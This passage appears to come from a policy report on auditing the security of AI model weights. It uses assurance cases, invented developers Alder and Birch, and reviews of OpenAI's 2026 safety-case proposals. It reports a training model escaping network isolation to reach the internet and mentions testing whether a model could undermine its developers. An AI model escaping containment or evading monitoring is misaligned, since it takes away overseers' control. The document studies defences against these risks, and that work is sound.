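| NSA and CISA advisory, 2023 | Common weaknesses from many tests, without names | With few developers, readers may guess whom a finding concerns |
| Industry registry proposed by Mitch and colleagues | Which models hold a certificate | It shows little about the attacker or the evidence |

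The nuclear regulator's approach suits model weights better than the health department's because it can expose a failure before anybody exploits it. A threshold based on the number of people affected would also miss the most important thefts, since a spy could copy a frontier model without accessing any customer's records. An AI regulator should instead publish every confirmed theft of protected weights, after a short delay if investigators need one.

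Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. A more detailed division could look like this:

| Audience | What it could receive | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board and security team | The full report, with every successful attack route | Names of staff who spoke in confidence |
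| The regulator | The full report and the deadline for each repair | Working passwords and attack code |
| Intelligence or defence agencies | Signs of state activity and the methods involved | Unrelated customer data and trade secrets |
| Other developers | Weaknesses they may share, once the first developer has had time to fix them | Anything that identifies the first developer |
| Business customers and insurers | Serious faults in the systems they rely on, under a confidentiality agreement | Attack routes |
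| The public | The attacker, systems and dates covered; who checked and who paid; the conclusion; the number of serious faults past their deadline | The location and nature of unfixed faults |

The regulator could avoid becoming a target itself by reading the most sensitive pages at the developer's premises and keeping only a summary and a digital fingerprint of the full document. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the document. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues propose. But the regulator should be able to ask for the auditor's original draft, as the Bank of England can.

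The most contentious item in the public column is the number of overdue faults. Developers could object that publishing it would show attackers which company is weakest. This is a fair concern about criminals, who often look for the easiest target, but a state that wants a particular model will probably examine its developer anyway. Developers would also have time to repair faults before they were counted as overdue. The government-enforced model would give them 30 days to fix a critical fault, and customers and legislators have a legitimate interest in knowing when a company misses that deadline.

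## How can mixed evidence be turned into one judgement?

An auditor can combine different kinds of evidence by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The main claim might be that a criminal group would fail to steal a model. The auditor divides this into smaller claims and lists the evidence for each one, along with the known reasons to doubt it. Readers who disagree with the conclusion can then see which step they reject, which they couldn't do with only a grade or an average.

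### From reactors to software

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method developed in Britain's nuclear industry in the years after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. It spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to show that they had identified and controlled their major hazards, instead of just following the government's detailed rules.

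Security specialists have used similar arguments for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, the vendor lists the threats and explains how the product counters each one, and an independent laboratory checks the explanation. In 2007 researchers at the Software Engineering Institute described how to write assurance cases for software security. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

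A security case is harder to write than a safety case in one respect, because it must hold up against a thief who looks for the weakest step in the argument, and not only against accidental failures such as a worn valve.

### A claim that specifies its own attacker

For model weights, the top claim could follow this template: "An attacker with resources R, starting from access A, would fail to copy the weights within time T, with confidence C, as long as conditions K hold."

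- R is the attacker's people, money and skill. RAND's classes OC1 to OC5 are a convenient shorthand.
- A is what the attacker can already do, such as send emails to staff or log in as an engineer.
- T is the period the claim covers.
- C is the probability, in the auditor's judgement, that the attacker fails.
- K lists the facts that have to stay true, such as a limit on outgoing data. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with conditions of this kind.

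Two developers can fill in the template without agreeing on which attacker matters, as long as they describe attackers in the same units and agree on what counts as copying the weights. In the example below, the attacker succeeds by taking data equal to a tenth of the full file's size, which is the margin RAND allows for compression.

If the top claim depends on several smaller ones, the auditor should usually be less sure that all of them are true than that any one of them is. Suppose the auditor is 95% sure of each of four claims. The chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%. These limits hold even if the doubts share a cause, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that safeguards fail independently.

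### One developer, three attackers

Alder is an invented developer with a one-terabyte model that only its own staff use. Its auditor has the following evidence:

- An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers every system that stores the weights.
- Alder meets 260 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set. One gap is a batch of missing training records. The other is that any of 12 backup administrators can restore a readable copy of the weights to an ordinary office server without a second approval.
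- Hardware limits everything that leaves the protected network to 100 kilobits a second.
- The auditor randomly chose 60 of the network's 2,000 machines, and all of them refused to read the weights with only one approval.
- Three red-teamers started from the internet and spent 12 weeks trying to reach the weights. They failed, although they tried to trick the backup administrators into giving up their logins.

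The auditor sets T at 12 weeks, or 84 days. Under the limit, a tenth of the file would take 93 days to transfer out, so an attacker who has to use that route will run out of time. The top claim is therefore true if four smaller claims are true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker won't find a copy that Alder has forgotten | The inventory matches the training and backup logs | A copy may have left no log entry |
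| The attacker can't move a copy outside the protected network | Login controls; the failed red-team exercise | A single backup administrator can do it |
| The limit applies to every link out of the network | Hardware inspection and measured traffic | Somebody may have added a maintenance line |
| Nobody carries the file out on a drive | Searches at the exit; locked machines | The testers didn't try to enter the building |

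The table makes it easier to see how much each piece of evidence contributes. The certificate isn't in the table because it mainly suggests that Alder is organised enough to keep the conditions true next month. The clean sample of machines matters less than it seems to. Almost 100 machines could still be faulty, but the limit on outgoing data would still constrain a thief who found one.

Alder has a fairly good case that it can resist an OC2 attacker, a lone professional with a few weeks and $10,000. The red team had more people and time than this attacker and still failed to take over an administrator's account. One failed exercise would prove very little alone, but this one supports a specific claim, and the login controls support the same claim. If the auditor is 95% sure of each smaller claim, the overall confidence is at least 80%.

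The OC3 claim is false because this class includes insiders, and a backup administrator could restore the weights to an office server and send out the whole file in 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit line. The auditor can confirm this by asking an administrator to restore a dummy file under the same rules. Once that works, the other 260 controls can't make the claim true. The red-team result can't either, because the testers never started with an administrator's account.

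Criminals outside the company could use the same gap by bribing an administrator. Suppose each of the 12 administrators independently has a 2% chance of accepting a bribe during the 12 weeks. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If every restoration required two administrators, the chance that enough of them accept would fall to about 2%. That second figure could be higher in practice, since two friends on the same night shift might well decide together.

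The OC3 result therefore depends on the backup gap and hardly at all on the missing training records. If Alder closed the gap and the testers then failed again with an administrator's account, the auditor might be 90% sure of each smaller claim against OC3, and so at least 60% sure overall.

Closing the gap wouldn't show whether Alder could withstand OC4, a state operation with 100 people and a year to work. Nobody has tested Alder against planted employees, tampered equipment or a stock of unknown software flaws. The limit on outgoing data still helps, but if the auditor extends T to the full year, a thief who stays hidden can finish in 93 days. The auditor should write "no estimate", because a low percentage would suggest evidence that doesn't exist.

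Even the OC2 claim would be void if Alder put the model on rented servers to offer it to the public. Those servers would hold the same weights without the same limit on outgoing data. The evidence would still be accurate, but it would describe only one of the places where somebody could steal the model.

A condition can also fail without anyone deciding to change it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation on 20 September 2026 through a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. It gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any security claim that depended on complete isolation would have been invalid as soon as the fault appeared, even if no one had noticed. Each condition therefore needs an alarm or a regular test.

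### Comparing Alder with a second developer

Birch, another invented developer, also has a one-terabyte model. It announces that its security "withstood a simulated state attack", while Alder claims only to stop criminals and insiders. Judged by these claims alone, Birch seems much more secure.

According to the report on Birch's exercise, four testers spent 12 weeks imitating a state group's methods. Together they worked 48 weeks, less than 1% of the labour in an OC4 operation. But they started with a senior engineer's account and still couldn't get a readable copy of the weights. Birch requires two approvals for every copy, including backups.

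Birch's weakness is that it lets data leave at up to 1 megabit a second, ten times Alder's limit. At that rate, a thief with a readable copy could take a tenth of the file in nine days. When the auditor planted a test transfer, Birch's staff stopped it after two days, when 22% of that tenth had left. Birch therefore depends on its staff noticing a theft, whereas Alder's hardware would slow a theft even if nobody noticed it.

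Suppose Birch's auditor gives the same confidence figures for OC2 and OC3 that Alder would have after its repair. In the template's terms, the two companies compare as follows.

| Over 12 weeks | Alder now | Alder after the repair | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 attacker, starting from the internet, fails | At least 80% | At least 80% | At least 80% |
| OC3 attacker, including an insider, fails | False | At least 60% | At least 60% |
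| OC4 attacker fails | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Main condition | Every copy stays behind the hardware limit | The same, and two people approve every restoration | Staff stop any unusual transfer within nine days |

For now, Birch has the better case, but only because of Alder's backups, not because it can resist a state. A regulator could not have learned this from either announcement. After the repair, the percentages no longer distinguish the companies, and the choice depends on whether a hardware limit is more likely to work than a security team's response. The regulator can investigate this narrower question by inspecting Alder's network links and sending more test transfers through Birch's.

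Some differences remain even when both claims use the same template. A senior engineer at Birch may have far fewer permissions than one at Alder, so A should describe what the account can do, not the job title. Two auditors may also give different figures, such as 60% and 80%, for the same evidence. The regulator can reduce this problem by giving both auditors both files and asking each to estimate all the figures.

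The regulator also can't use the template to determine whether stopping OC3 attackers is enough. Someone still has to decide that, based on the harm a stolen model could do.

### Can people argue themselves into false confidence?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. At Alder, the people writing the safety case might write 20 pages on the hardware limit and never ask how the backups work.

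In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by assuming that its model weights are secure because it has never noticed a theft.

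Appointing an independent challenger is the usual remedy, but independence isn't sufficient. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave found had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check and later supported them anyway. The challenger also needs access to the systems and a duty to look for a way in, and should record an estimate before reading the developer's.

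Leveson preferred to try to show that a system is unsafe. An auditor of Alder could start from the claim "one employee could copy the weights within a week" and look for such an employee. This would probably lead to the backup administrators sooner than a review of 262 controls. If a thorough search found nobody, that would be better evidence that no single employee could do it than a well-written argument would be.

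### Where do the percentages come from?

Another objection is that the confidence figures are guesses, which is true of Alder's and Birch's percentages. A combined figure of "at least 60%" is only as reliable as the four 90% estimates it is calculated from.

The calculation is still useful for finding out which guess matters. If an outside expert is only 70% sure that nobody could carry a drive out of the building, the lower limit falls from 60% to 40%. The auditor can then spend the next week on the building's exits instead of reading more policies. Several experts should make their estimates separately, and the report should give the range, because an average would hide a spread from 30% to 90%.

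Auditors can also test the experts who supply the estimates by asking each one, before every red-team exercise, how likely the testers are to reach the target. If an expert says 10% before each of 20 exercises and the testers succeed in eight, auditors should give little weight to that expert's next estimate. These results wouldn't show how well the expert judges state operations, for which nobody has a comparable record.

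Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute proposed an alternative to percentages, which is to list the specific reasons for doubt and report how many the evidence has eliminated, such as three out of five. This avoids false precision, but the count can mislead as much as a share of controls. Alder could eliminate every doubt except the one about backups and report a nearly perfect result. The auditor should therefore describe each remaining doubt and what an attacker could do if it proved justified.

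### What if there is no evidence about states?

The most serious limit of an assurance case for frontier developers is that it can't create evidence about attackers whom nobody has observed or imitated.

When the auditor divides the claim, part of the problem becomes easier because some of the smaller claims, such as the one about the limit on outgoing data, apply to both spies and criminals. An intelligence agency could then review the claims that depend on secret knowledge, such as whether a foreign service could tamper with the hardware that enforces the limit.

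A regulator will still have to decide with a lot of uncertainty remaining. For a model whose theft by a state would be intolerable, the regulator should treat "no estimate" as a failure to make the case, because the developer is asking for permission to take the risk. For a less dangerous model, the regulator could accept "no estimate" and require only the OC3 claim.

### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges as models become more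 capable.

The proposal is mainly about misaligned models rather than thieves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company after training. But some of the evidence would also be useful in a case about the security of model weights. OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof records of its agents' activity and repeatedly using checkpoints from its own frontier runs to attack the isolated training environment.

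According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's procedure for challenging a safety case is more detailed than its definition of one. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new flaw could invalidate it, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

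These rules address several of the faults in the Nimrod case, and a security auditor could adopt most of them. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, and stopping a run could hurt their employer or their colleagues. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thought that following the whole list would be a big improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

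By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also stated that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the training environment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. An outside auditor could test that figure, although it excludes the time staff take to notice a problem and give the order.

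The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that their work will complement the safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, one of which is that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to undermine its developers.

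Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi objects that Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

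The four assessments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists access to model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, but none of the projects it describes tests whether an employee or an outsider could steal the weights. Favourable reports from all four would therefore provide no evidence for most of the smaller claims in a case like Alder's.

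Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. For the first threshold, it wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model, so a developer might meet them without showing that its weights are hard to steal.
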